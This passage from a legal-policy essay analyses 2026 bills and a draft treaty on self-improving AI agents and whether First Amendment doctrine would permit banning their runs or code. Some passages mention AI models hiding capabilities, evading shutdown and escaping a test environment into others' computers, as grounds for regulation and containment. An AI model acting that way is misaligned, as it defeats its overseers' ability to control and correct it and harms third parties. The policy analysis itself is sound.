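The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let companies run their models until something went wrong. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a company to shut down or slow a model. Grounds for an order would include a model's efforts to hide its capabilities or evade shutdown, a loss of control, and conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. Companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to obey such orders. The bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue and, generally, to models developed with at least $100 million worth of computing power. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

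This is an execution rule under which a model could face a shutdown order after a serious accident, whether or not it has ever improved anything. A self-improving loop that runs for a year without incident stays lawful. This approach spares officials from having to define self-improvement, but some of the listed events, such as ten deaths, are harms that a rule on self-improving agents is supposed to prevent.

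An order could still stop small loops indirectly. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, depended on rented models. If the company supplying a loop's model had to switch the model off, the loop would stop until its owner found another. A loop running on downloaded weights would continue, because the company that released them cannot switch off other people's copies.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, backed the kill-switch bill but did not endorse the Sanders and Casar ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

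The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), from Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, would regulate even less. Its one prohibition applies to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, who may not agree to test a frontier system before its release unless the agreement meets certain conditions. The bill does not restrict self-improving AI itself. The developer must agree to disclose, on request, how far it used AI to build the system, which could include an estimate of how much of that work was done "without human review" and how the estimate was made. The testers must also examine whether the system can do AI research by itself, and the director must assess wider trends in that ability.

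The case for the bill is that the government can't set a sensible limit on something it doesn't measure. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a release from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, the federal government has no reliable way to track how fast labs are handing research over to their own AI systems. But the bill doesn't require any developer to sign a testing agreement, and it sets no penalty. A lab with something awkward to disclose could decline to sign, so officials might learn least about the labs that matter most.

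### A treaty that would forbid the research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much more restrictive approach, including controls that these bills leave out. The draft treaty, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold for the Sanders and Casar pause. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many university laboratories as well as companies.

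Scher and colleagues do not think limits on computing are enough, because better algorithms could keep making AI more capable on the same hardware. Their proposed treaty would therefore also require laws against research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Governments would interview researchers and run whistleblower programmes. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, and treat a new algorithm as evidence of forbidden research. The treaty would make exceptions for safe, narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

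A research ban like this would restrict publication even without a separate rule against it. If a new training method is evidence of a crime, publishing a paper that describes it is close to confessing. Autoresearch would be a likely target despite its small size, since its purpose is to find better training methods. The treaty would cover the cheap experiments that escape Becker's cap, but only by forbidding scientific work that the First Amendment protects. The First Amendment would still bind Congress after the treaty was signed.

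Scher and colleagues also make an estimate that counts against the domestic bills. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Casar has said that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He and Sanders would direct the government to seek an agreement, but their pause would take effect without one. Six months could still help a legislature that needed time to write better rules, but it is a weak basis for a permanent ban.

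### Which proposals would affect a small run

Only Becker's bill and the kill-switch bill are clearly execution rules. Newsom's recommendations would lead to an execution rule if legislators kept the word "use". It is unclear whether the bills from McNerney, from Khanna, and from Sanders and Casar are execution rules. The Whitesides and Harrigan bill restricts neither running nor publishing.

| Proposal | Act reached | Who is covered | Threshold | Penalty | University or hobbyist run |
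|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker, California | Self-improvement above a share of compute; early internal use of new models | The five fastest-moving labs | Limits reviewed quarterly | None reported | Not covered |
| McNerney, California | "Development" of recursive self-improvement | Unclear | None reported | None reported | Unclear |
| Newsom's recommendations | Development and use of recursive self-improvement | AI developers | A cap set by the state | None reported | Unclear |
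| Khanna, federal (planned) | Unclear; a ban on self-improving models | Mainly four large companies | None reported | Criminal, for disabling safeguards or knowingly deploying an unauthorised system | Unclear |
| Sanders and Casar, federal | Developing or deploying superintelligence; developing advanced AI during the pause | Any person or entity | Capability for the ban; 10^25 training operations for the pause | Up to 20 years in prison; corporate death penalty | Possibly covered by the ban; well below the pause |
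| Lieu and Moran, federal | Running a model after an order to stop or slow it | Companies with $500 million in yearly AI revenue | Models using $100 million of compute | Up to $20 million a day | Not covered, but could lose a rented model |
| Whitesides and Harrigan, federal | Signing a testing agreement without disclosure terms | A federal official, and developers who choose to sign | Frontier systems | None | Not covered |
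| Draft treaty | Large training runs, unmonitored chips and restricted research | People and companies in member countries | 10^22 and 10^24 operations; 16 H100s | National penalties; sanctions against states | Usually below the compute limits; research could be covered |

The compute thresholds are far above what hobbyists use. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. At full speed, one chip would take nearly four months to reach the treaty's monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations, and more than 300 years to reach 10^25. A night of autoresearch on one chip uses several hundred times less compute than the monitoring threshold.

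The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. It trains no model, so running it adds no training operations. But the commercial model inside such a loop may have taken more than 10^25 operations to train. A student who writes a scaffold around that model could be "developing" an advanced AI system or only using one. The Sanders and Casar bill needs an explicit answer, because the student's criminal liability could depend on it.

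Exempting small runs is probably the right choice for now, because the improvements METR found in its training contest were shallow and policing runs in people's homes would be expensive and intrusive. The drawback is that a covered lab could copy a scaffold improved in an exempt run.

### Whether Congress could block the state bills

Even if California's bills become law, Congress could override them, because under the Constitution a valid federal statute overrides, or "preempts", conflicting state law. In July 2025 an attempt to attach a five-year ban on state AI rules to President Trump's tax-and-spending bill failed in the Senate. *Craft Congress-Proof AI Law, State Senator Says* (Wu, 2025) reports that McNerney expected another attempt and urged his colleagues to write laws that could withstand it.

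A draft House bill would bar state laws on model development, but it has no legal force while it remains a draft. The president's opposition to AI regulation also cannot by itself cancel a state statute.

If Congress enacted the draft, the ambiguity of "development" would hurt the states. Becker's cap clearly would not survive, because it limits the computing that labs use to build new models. McNerney's pause would be even harder to save, because its description includes the word "development". A state would have a better chance with a rule about use, such as a ban on giving a self-modifying agent open access to the internet while it runs, though the lab would argue that running the agent is how it develops models. A state legislature that wants its rule to survive should therefore regulate a specific hazard of the run rather than define the offence by the model it produces.

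A federal law could also displace state rules without mentioning them. Suppose Khanna's agency licensed a lab to train a successor model, and the training would exceed California's cap. The lab could obey both governments by staying under the cap, so the two laws would not directly conflict. But a court can strike down a state law that obstructs the purpose of a federal one, and the lab would argue that Congress wanted the agency to make the final decision. Newsom has asked Congress to treat California's framework as "a floor, not a ceiling". Sponsors of a federal bill who agree with him could prevent much of the dispute by adding a sentence that allows states to set stricter limits.

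## Whether running a loop is speech

Opponents of any state or federal execution rule will probably sue, claiming that running an AI agent is speech. If that claim succeeds, the rule loses much of its legal advantage over a ban on publishing code. The closest precedents, which involve flags, military recruiters, an adult bookshop and a program for trading Swiss francs, mostly favour the government, but the Supreme Court has left one important question open.

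### Conduct with a message

In May 1970, just after American troops entered Cambodia and National Guardsmen killed four students at Kent State University, a college student in Seattle taped a peace symbol to his own American flag and hung it upside down from his apartment window. Police arrested him under a law against attaching symbols to the flag. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned his conviction in *Spence v. Washington* (1974) because he had meant to convey a particular message and people who saw the flag were very likely to understand it. The timing helped make his message clear, and the justices remarked that by 1974 a student's upside-down flag might have seemed merely bizarre.

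The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same test in *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the case of a man who burned a flag at the end of a protest march. Federal law recommended burning to dispose of worn-out flags, and Texas allowed this. The state's statute punished burning a flag only when it was likely to offend people. The offence therefore depended on the message, and the Court ruled the conviction unconstitutional.

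An overnight run of autoresearch fails this test. The owner is asleep, nobody is watching, and a GPU at full load looks much the same whether it is training a language model or rendering an animation.

Explaining the run to bystanders would do little to make it speech. *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) concerned law schools that kept military recruiters at a distance because they objected to the armed forces' policy on gay service members. Congress then made their universities' federal funding depend on giving the military the same access as other employers. The schools argued that their treatment of recruiters expressed disapproval. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that someone who saw an interview off campus could not tell whether the school disapproved, its rooms were full or the recruiters preferred to be elsewhere. The Court said that the First Amendment protects conduct only if it is inherently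 expressive. Otherwise, a man could turn tax evasion into speech by announcing that he was protesting against the tax authorities.

If a programmer ran a self-improving agent outside the Capitol under a banner denouncing the ban, most of the message would come from the banner. Even if a court found the run expressive, the programmer might lose under intermediate scrutiny, as O'Brien did.

### Text that no person reads

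Courts use the *Spence* test for acts that people do not usually perform to communicate, such as burning cloth. They don't ask a novelist to prove that readers will take away a particular message. A challenger would therefore do better to argue that a run is a kind of writing. This is partly true, because a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine produces a great deal of text in English and Python.

The most useful precedent on text of this kind concerns Recurrence, a system for trading currency futures that a company called AVCO sold from 1989 for up to $4,500. The later versions were programs that monitored the market and issued buy and sell signals. AVCO told customers in its advertisements to follow the signals "with no second-guessing". It also advertised that a $10,000 account had grown to $544,704, without disclosing that the trades were hypothetical. Customers lost money. The federal regulator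 sued AVCO and its owner, Anthony Vartuli, partly because AVCO had never registered as a trading adviser. Vartuli argued that Recurrence was speech, and that the government could not require people to register before speaking.

The Second Circuit's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000) agreed that requiring registration before protected speech is a classic prior restraint. But the court held that the trading program Recurrence, as AVCO sold it, was not protected speech, because AVCO intended its signals to produce trades without engaging the customer's mind or will. The court saw no real difference between a customer obeying every signal and a wire carrying the signals straight to the market.

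In a self-improving loop such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, no person stands between the suggested improvement and the edit, or between the edit and the next test. The government would therefore have an easier case than it had against AVCO, whose customers could hesitate before acting. A year later, in *Corley*, the same court read *Vartuli* to mean that what a programmer communicates to a computer is never protected, although the same code may also communicate with other programmers.

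*Vartuli* allows regulation of only some instructions. The Second Circuit told the trial judge to narrow the order against AVCO, because the company might have a right to publish the same program as commentary on the markets. It also noted that doctors, military officers and religious leaders give orders, and called for careful analysis before any court denies protection to such words. One of the three judges declined to join the constitutional reasoning. A researcher who pauses the loop after every round to read the agent's proposal and argue with it is also quite unlike the obedient customers AVCO wanted. However, legislators are mainly worried about loops that run without this kind of human control.

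### Banning the ink

A ban on running self-improving agents could burden speech even if the run expresses nothing, much as a ban on paper would.

In 1982 a deputy sheriff in Kenmore, New York, found that customers of an adult bookshop were having sex and soliciting prostitution there with the management's knowledge. County officials sued to close the building for a year under a public-health law. The owners objected that the closure would stop them from selling books, and New York's highest court agreed that it went further than necessary. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). It reasoned that almost every penalty makes it harder for someone to speak. A thief in prison, for example, can't give speeches in the park. The Court said First Amendment scrutiny applies only if the punished conduct had a significant expressive element, as O'Brien's did,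 or if the law inevitably singled out people engaged in expression.

The Court's example of singling out was *Minneapolis Star* (1983), in which it struck down a Minnesota tax on large purchases of newsprint and ink. Buying ink expresses nothing, but newspapers paid almost all of the tax.

*Minneapolis Star* is probably the best precedent for an AI company. The tax in that case did not stop anyone from printing a newspaper, so a lab would not need to prove that a rule had silenced it. Becker's cap would apply to five labs, which could argue that their models produce text, images and code for the public and that the state had singled them out for a special burden.

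The comparison is imperfect because a newspaper uses ink in every copy, whereas a lab can answer all of its users' questions without running a self-improvement loop. The cap delays the next model but doesn't limit what people can ask or read today.

The Supreme Court has not settled how directly a law must burden speech for the First Amendment to apply. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), it reviewed a law that would in effect ban TikTok from the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court said it had no clear framework for deciding when a rule on non-expressive activity needs closer review because it falls disproportionately on speakers. It suggested that the number of causal steps between the law and the burden might matter. It then assumed that the First Amendment applied, but upheld the law. Since the Court hesitated over a platform to which American users had uploaded more than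 5.5 billion videos in 2023, a lab whose overnight experiments have no audience can't be confident that the First Amendment covers them. A trial judge may well do as the Court did, assuming that the First Amendment covers the run and then testing the rule.

The labs' argument gets stronger as the ban gets broader. The Scientific American article that compared AI with driverless cars also described a hypothetical law against training or using any model above a certain size. Supporters would say that the law restricts computation and affects artists only incidentally. Opponents would reply that people use these models largely to make prose, pictures, music and video, so restricting expression would be one of the law's main effects. The article's example is *Unsupervised*, a work that the artist Refik Anadol made with AI for display at New York's Museum of Modern Art. A size limit could prevent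 similar works, while a rule confined to self-improving agents would still let Anadol use any existing model.

### Whose speech is a model's output?

If what an AI system writes is protected speech, a challenger can argue that the run that produces it deserves protection too. In *AI + 1A*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues combatively for protecting the output, starting from the rights of readers. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court relied on the rights of the addressee, an American who wanted to read a Chinese magazine. Barthold concludes that people may receive information whatever its source, so nobody has to prove that a chatbot has rights of its own.

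Barthold also argues that AI companies express themselves through their models. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media company engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. An AI company similarly chooses its training data, its objectives and the requests its model will refuse. When Google's image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in 2024, the public blamed Google. Barthold takes this as evidence that people see a model's output as its maker's expression.

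A further argument draws on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had barred pharmacies from selling records of each doctor's prescriptions for use in drug marketing, and had barred drug companies from using those records to market to doctors without the doctors' consent. The state argued that it was regulating a commodity. The Supreme Court struck down the law and said that creating and sharing information is speech. In a line that Barthold quotes, it called facts "the beginning point for much of the speech" that advances human knowledge. A loop that finds out which training method works best creates such facts. But Vermont had aimed its law at particular speakers and their marketing, and the Court also confirmed that rules on commerce or conduct may burden speech incidentally.

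Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, goes further and treats a model's weights as pure speech. Paradis argues that weights encode human writing that somebody selected, so a model trained only on Fox News would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC. Paradis compares a legal limit on a model's size to a limit on a photograph's resolution, but gives algorithms less protection because they mostly tell a computer how to do something.

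Paradis's position would, surprisingly, give more protection to autoresearch, which trains a language model, than to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites instructions. Rozenshtein's emphasis on what people can read leads to the opposite ranking. Autoresearch also fits poorly with Paradis's main point, that people express a view of the world when they choose a model's training data. Karpathy's agent isn't allowed to change the data, so banning the run would not affect that choice.

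Salib, a legal scholar who supports strong AI safety laws, argues in the *Washington University Law Review* that a model's output is nobody's protected speech. The model has no constitutional rights. Its developer can't predict most of what it will write and would disagree with some of it. Its user asked a question to get an answer they didn't already have. Salib thinks the output is not the developer's speech, much as a child's remarks are not her parents' speech.

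Salib disagrees with several other scholars. By his account, Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson think a model's output will often be its creators' speech, while Cass Sunstein thinks it is better understood as the users' speech. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy, as Lawfare summarises them, reach Salib's conclusion by a different argument. They say machine output lacks "speech certainty" because no human speaker knows the content of the output as the model produces it.

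The weak point of that test is that people often speak without knowing exactly what they will produce. Barthold gives the example of Jackson Pollock, who did not know where every drop of paint would land. But Pollock watched the canvas and decided when to stop. Someone who starts an agent and leaves it running overnight has made far fewer choices, but still some.

Even Salib thinks users get some protection, so the practical disagreement is about how much. People have an interest in hearing speech from sources that have no First Amendment rights, such as foreigners abroad, and the government needs a legitimate and genuine reason to interfere with it. People also use AI to help compose their own speech, and Salib would apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that restrict that use.

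The courts have said little so far. A mother sued Character.AI after her teenage son had conversations with a chatbot on its platform and then killed himself. According to *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026), the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was "not prepared", at that early stage, to hold that a language model's output is speech. The ruling let the lawsuit continue but did not finally decide that such output is unprotected, and the case then settled.

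The judge relied on a separate opinion in *Moody*, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a language model decides which posts count as hateful. Barthold complains that in 2025 the judge in *Garcia*, the Ninth Circuit and a North Carolina court all treated her question more like an answer. Policy writer Dean Ball's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?*, published in Hyperdimensional just after *Moody*, found that almost every justice had expressed some doubt about whether using AI tools is protected speech, at least in that context.

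Most of this debate concerns text that a person reads, such as the chatbot's messages to the boy in *Garcia*. The agent in a self-improving loop writes mainly for itself, and the person in charge may look only at a final score. A court could therefore accept everything Barthold says about chatbots and still uphold a rule against running the loop. Barthold allows the government to regulate an AI company's cybersecurity and energy use, but objects to the government dictating what goes into or comes out of a model. A limit on how long an agent may modify itself unattended looks more like a cybersecurity rule.

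### An essay and a scaffold

Suppose a columnist leaves an agent to redraft an essay overnight. Another model scores each draft, and the agent revises its own page of writing advice before trying again. In the morning the columnist reads the best drafts, picks one and edits it.

This is close to the generative art in the Scientific American article, and a court would probably find that the First Amendment applies. The columnist chose the subject, reads the result and will publish it. Even under Salib's theory, the agent is a tool for composing speech. *Vartuli* is of little use to the government, because nobody expects the columnist to obey the essay.

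A court might still want to know how much of the essay is the columnist's own. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* asks whether First Amendment law could borrow from copyright law, which has spent nearly a decade deciding how to treat machine-made works that lack a meaningful human contribution. The columnist would do fairly well under such a test. But Lawfare warns that excluding AI output from the First Amendment could lead to more surveillance and less anonymity where the human share is in dispute, since investigators might have to go through a writer's drafts to find out who wrote what.

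The ban would also achieve very little here, since Khanna and Becker are not worried about an agent that gets better at essays. If the law exempted literary uses, officials would have to sort runs by subject matter, and the law could be challenged as content-based. It would be safer to define the offence by what the program changes. For example, a rule might cover an agent that alters its own tools or training procedure, but not one that revises a page of advice about prose.

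The Darwin Gödel Machine is a harder case for a challenger. Its loop writes and executes each new version of the agent, which then edits and executes the next. The output is readable Python, which the First Amendment covers once somebody publishes it. A challenger could therefore compare banning the production of that text to banning a printing press, but the comparison doesn't account for the execution.

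If the agent only wrote its proposed changes into a file, the file would be a suggestion for a person to read, and a ban on producing it would come close to a ban on writing. When the program runs the changed agent, it puts the changes into effect without anyone exercising judgment first, which is why Recurrence lost its protection. A statute that forbids *executing* a self-modified agent without human review would therefore be easier to defend than one that forbids *generating* the modification. The statute would still have to define what counts as review.

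### An experiment that nobody has published yet

Suppose a university laboratory runs autoresearch to find out whether an agent can discover better training methods than the laboratory's graduate students can. The researchers intend to publish whatever they find, and they will have nothing to publish without the run.

In the 1970s, when scientists and local governments were arguing about the safety of recombinant DNA, legal scholars considered whether the First Amendment protects research as well as publication. John Robertson argued in *The Scientist's Right to Research* (1977) that a right to publish findings means little if the government can stop the research that produces them, so the First Amendment must protect that research too. Richard Delgado and David Millen made a similar case for scientific inquiry a year later in *God, Galileo, and Government*. Robertson accepted that the government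 could restrict research methods that harm people, but thought it would need a much better reason to forbid research out of fear of what scientists might learn.

The Supreme Court has never squarely adopted this view, and some of its cases weigh against it. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), it rejected an American's claim that the First Amendment gave him a right to travel to Cuba to see conditions there for himself. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that keeping people out of the White House also limits what they can learn about how the country is run, but does not give them a First Amendment right to enter. But in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Court said that press freedom would mean little without some protection for gathering news, although it required reporters to testify before grand juries.

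The researchers' best precedent may be *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Seventh Circuit sided with a civil liberties group that wanted to make audio recordings of police officers at work in public. The court reasoned that the right to publish a recording would be insecure if the state could forbid people to make one. A laboratory could argue that the right to publish experimental results is insecure in the same way if the state can forbid the experiment. Opponents could reply that a recording is ready to publish as soon as it exists, whereas an experiment is something a scientist does and later describes. Many experiments also carry risks that recording does not, and wanting to write about nerve agents does not give a chemist the right to make them.

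A complete ban on running the loop would still harm science. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain did not come from self-improvement, and they learned this only by running the loop with and without it. Under the ban, they could have published a guess but not tested it. Their finding would also have been useful to the legislators.

The researchers' speech claim depends largely on why the government wants to stop the run. If it fears that an unattended agent with its permissions switched off will damage other people's computers, it is regulating a dangerous method, and Robertson's theory would allow that. If it fears that the run will discover a better way to train AI, it is trying to prevent knowledge, and the researchers have a much stronger claim. Most of the 2026 proposals reflect both fears. Their sponsors would say that they want to prevent a dangerous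 system, and that a paper describing how to build one is a separate matter. That answer works well for a large lab whose run ends with a powerful new model, but less well for autoresearch, whose most valuable product is the training method it discovers.

The university's claim is therefore stronger than that of a hobbyist who runs the same three files out of curiosity, but it probably would not defeat a containment rule. Sponsors can make such a rule easier to defend by choosing their stated reasons carefully. In *Sorrell*, the Supreme Court used Vermont's own legislative findings as evidence that the state wanted to weaken one side's message. Findings about escaped agents and damaged computers would help a government lawyer defend an execution rule, while a finding that nobody should learn how to build a better AI would help the rule's challengers.

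## Testing both kinds of rule under the First Amendment

A badly worded statute will fail even if its findings are careful, so a fair comparison needs actual wording. The two model statutes below have the same purpose and use the same definition. Statute A forbids distributing the source code of self-improving agents, and Statute B forbids running them above a certain scale without approval.

> *Purpose.* The purpose of both statutes is to prevent self-improving agents from damaging computer systems or escaping their operators' control. *Definition.* A self-improving agent is a program in which an AI agent repeatedly changes its own code or training, or another AI system's, and uses test results to choose which version to build on, without a person reviewing each change before it runs. Reviewing a change means reading it with the power to reject it. *Statute A.* No person may knowingly distribute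 the source code of a self-improving agent to the public. *Statute B.* (1) No person may knowingly run a self-improving agent on more than 1,000 AI chips at once without approval from the Office of AI Safety. (2) The Office must approve the run if the agent cannot reach outside systems, a person can stop it at any time, and it cannot alter its own logs. (3) The Office must decide within 14 days and give written reasons for any refusal. The applicant may challenge a refusal in court. (4) Nothing in this statute restricts writing, publishing or discussing code.

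The figure of 1,000 chips is a placeholder. At about $3 per chip per hour, a run that size would cost about $72,000 a day, more than hobbyists and most universities could afford. The definition covers the Darwin Gödel Machine and autoresearch. It excludes changes to plain-English instructions, which exempts the columnist's essay-writing agent but also exempts a loop that improves itself only by rewriting its own prompt.

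### Four conditions from a burned draft card

In 1965 Congress made it a crime to destroy a draft card. David O'Brien burned his on the steps of a Boston courthouse in March 1966 and was convicted. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the burning was partly speech but upheld the conviction because the law met four conditions. It was within the government's constitutional power, it furthered an important interest, that interest was unrelated to suppressing expression, and the law restricted expression no more than was essential.

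This test applies to Statute B only if a court first finds that the statute burdens some speech, such as the university experiment. The comparison below assumes such a finding.

Both statutes meet the condition that the government have the constitutional power to enact them. Congress can regulate interstate commerce, which includes online distribution of software and the business of large data centres, and states have a general power to protect public safety.

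The Court did not require much for an interest to count as important. It was enough that a draft card proved its owner had registered and reminded him to report a change of address. Keeping AI agents out of other people's computers matters at least as much. The Court also did not object that a separate regulation already required men to carry their cards, so Statute B could overlap with existing laws against hacking.

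In later cases the Court has required more evidence. Congress passed a law making cable companies carry local broadcast channels because it feared that many stations would fail without cable viewers. When the companies challenged the law, the Court said in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) that the government must show that the harm is real and that the law will relieve it directly and materially. It sent the case back for more evidence, and three years later, with a much larger record, it upheld the law five to four. The majority deferred to Congress's predictions because they were reasonable inferences from substantial evidence.

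Statute A is weak here because anyone who could pay for a dangerous run could probably have an agent rebuild the code from a paper. It also would not cover the runs that worry legislators most. A lab that kept its code private could run a self-improving agent on 100,000 chips without violating the statute.

Statute B applies to the run itself, and each of its conditions for approval addresses a way a run could go wrong. The government would still have to show that it can enforce the rule, since an unenforceable rule may not relieve the harm either.

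The statutes also differ on whether the government's interest is unrelated to expression. O'Brien would have broken the law even if he had burned his draft card in private. Similarly, Statute B applies to secret runs as well as public ones, and the reasons for it would be the same if nobody read what the agent wrote.

For Statute A, the answer depends on how the government expects the harm to happen. If it fears that people will run the file without reading it, it is concerned with what the code does, as in *Corley*. If it fears that engineers will study the code and build something better, it is trying to stop them from learning. There is reason to suspect the second motive because Statute A singles out source code, the version that programmers write for one another.

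A court that took the more suspicious view would apply strict scrutiny. The challenger could then argue that Statute B is a less restrictive means, since it serves the same purpose without restricting publication.

Even under intermediate scrutiny, Statute A probably restricts too much. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court relaxed *O'Brien*'s requirement that a restriction be no greater than "essential." After complaints about loud concerts in Central Park, New York City had required performers to use the city's sound equipment and technician. A lower court thought the city should have tried something less intrusive, but the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral rule is narrow enough if the government would achieve its aim less effectively without it and if it does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

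Suppose 10,000 people would download a published scaffold, and five of them could pay for 1,000 chips. Statute A would keep the code from all 10,000, including students, security researchers and anyone who wants to try it on a single GPU. Statute B would restrict only the five, and only until they met its safety conditions. In *Ward*, the Court also considered whether performers had other ways to reach their audience. Programmers could still publish papers and give lectures under either statute, but only Statute B would also let them publish the code.

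Narrowing Statute A to packaged products, like the device Huang planned to sell, would make it easier to defend, but the statute would do even less about a lab that sells no such product.

### How much proof a prediction needs

A legislature would pass either statute to prevent a worst case, so it can't wait for proof of that case. Two Supreme Court rulings from 2025 suggest that the lack of proof is less of an obstacle than it once was.

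Congress passed the TikTok law partly because it feared that China would use the app to gather data on 170 million Americans. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court did not require proof that China had already done so. Chinese law required TikTok's parent company to assist Chinese intelligence work, and the Court thought Congress could reasonably infer from the evidence that China might use that power. The Court gave extra weight to the government's judgment because national security threats are hard to assess in advance. TikTok had proposed milder measures, including a security agreement with the government, but the Court let Congress choose the stronger one.

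*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) concerned a Texas law that requires a website to check visitors' ages if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. The website operators argued for strict scrutiny because the law applies to sites based on what they show. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law by six votes to three. It reasoned that Texas's power to keep such material from children includes the power to require age checks, so the burden on adults was incidental. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that strict scrutiny should apply to a law that burdens adults' access to protected speech because of its content.

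The sponsors of Statute B could argue by analogy to *Paxton* that if a state may forbid dangerous runs, it may make operators show that a run is safe, and that any burden on harmless experiments is incidental. *Paxton* gives much less support to Statute A, because states have no established power to keep source code away from adults. The analogy is imperfect for Statute B too, because American law has treated children's access to sexual material as a special category for decades and has no such tradition for self-modifying software.

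The evidence for Statute B is stronger on containment than on acceleration. The July breach at Hugging Face shows that AI agents can escape a test environment and get into someone else's computers. This is good evidence for requiring containment, though the government would still have to explain why self-improving agents need a separate rule. The claim that a self-improvement loop will accelerate until nobody can control it is a prediction, and METR's few shallow improvements to a small model are weak evidence for it. A legislature would do well to justify Statute B mainly by the need for containment and to cite acceleration as a reason for acting early.

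Congress would also be in a better position than California to defend such a rule. Much of the Court's deference in *TikTok* came from the fact that the case involved a foreign adversary and that Congress is responsible for national security. A state that predicts an AI disaster has neither advantage. The Court also stressed that its ruling was narrow and noted that it had decided the case quickly. The company applied to the Court in mid-December, and the Court ruled on 17 January, two days before the ban was due to begin.

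### When a permit is a prior restraint

Statute B makes people ask permission before a run, so a challenger will call it a prior restraint. Statute A, as written, is not a prior restraint because it punishes people only after they publish. It would be closer to one if officials could license some distributors, or if a judge ordered a programmer not to post a particular file.

Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore cinema manager, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him for not submitting it. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) because an exhibitor whose film the board rejected would have had to sue and might have waited months for a decision. The Court required the censor to go to court and prove its case, and required a quick ruling. The Ninth Circuit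 later found these safeguards missing from the encryption rules.

Statute B would fail those requirements, since it leaves the applicant to sue and gives the court no deadline. But *Freedman* concerned officials who decided what people could watch. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court considered a rule requiring a permit for any park event with more than 50 people, whether a rally or a picnic. The justices unanimously held that a content-neutral permit scheme does not need *Freedman*'s safeguards, though it does need standards clear enough to guide officials and let a court check their decisions. Chicago's ordinance listed 13 grounds for refusal, set a 28-day limit for decisions and required officials to explain each refusal.

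Statute B is much closer to Chicago's permit. The Office has to approve any run that meets three conditions, none of which concerns what the agent produces. The weakest condition is that the agent "cannot reach outside systems". A loop that rents its model from another company has to contact that company. If the Office could allow this for one applicant and not another, a court might find that the Office had too much discretion. The statute should therefore list the permitted connections.

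A cautious drafter might add *Freedman*'s safeguards anyway, in case a court decided that the rule was content-based. But the Office would then need a court order to stop each unsafe run, and if it were understaffed, it might have to let some of them go ahead.

Mark and Scher draw a similar distinction between approving models and classifying research. Under their approval scheme, developers would have to show that a model is safe before training it, releasing its weights or offering it online. They compare this to nuclear licensing, which requires one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it. They expect courts to treat approval as an "administrative prior restraint" and to allow it, even if the First Amendment covers the models, because applicants would have procedural protections. They consider classifying research a classic prior restraint that is much harder to defend.

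Their reasoning fits Statute B better than a rule on releasing weights. Someone who releases a model is giving the public something, and may have an audience waiting. An operator who starts a loop is closer to a company switching on a reactor. Mark and Scher are less sure that regulators could keep up, since agencies move slowly compared with AI. Even a 14-day limit is about as long as the whole Darwin Gödel Machine experiment took. Their analysis is also tentative. In Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a summary of the project, the supervising institute says that the subject was outside its expertise and that the paper is a starting point.

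Laboratories can also keep dangerous findings to themselves. Mark and Scher recall that physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld several nuclear papers before the United States entered the Second World War, including one showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists, who had measured graphite wrongly, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Voluntary secrecy raises no First Amendment problem because the amendment restrains only the government.

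### How Statute B could still fail

Sensible-sounding changes, such as limiting Statute B to agents that write research about AI or exempting agents that do medical research, could make it much harder to defend. Either change would make the rule depend on the subject of the agent's output, which would open it to the objection that it is content-based. The Regulatory Review's *Are Government Restrictions on AI Constitutional?* suggests that restrictions on using AI may violate the First Amendment for this reason. The objection is persuasive against a law that favours or forbids particular subjects, but weak against Statute B as drafted, because an inspector can apply the statute by checking what the program alters and how many chips it uses, without considering the ideas in its output.

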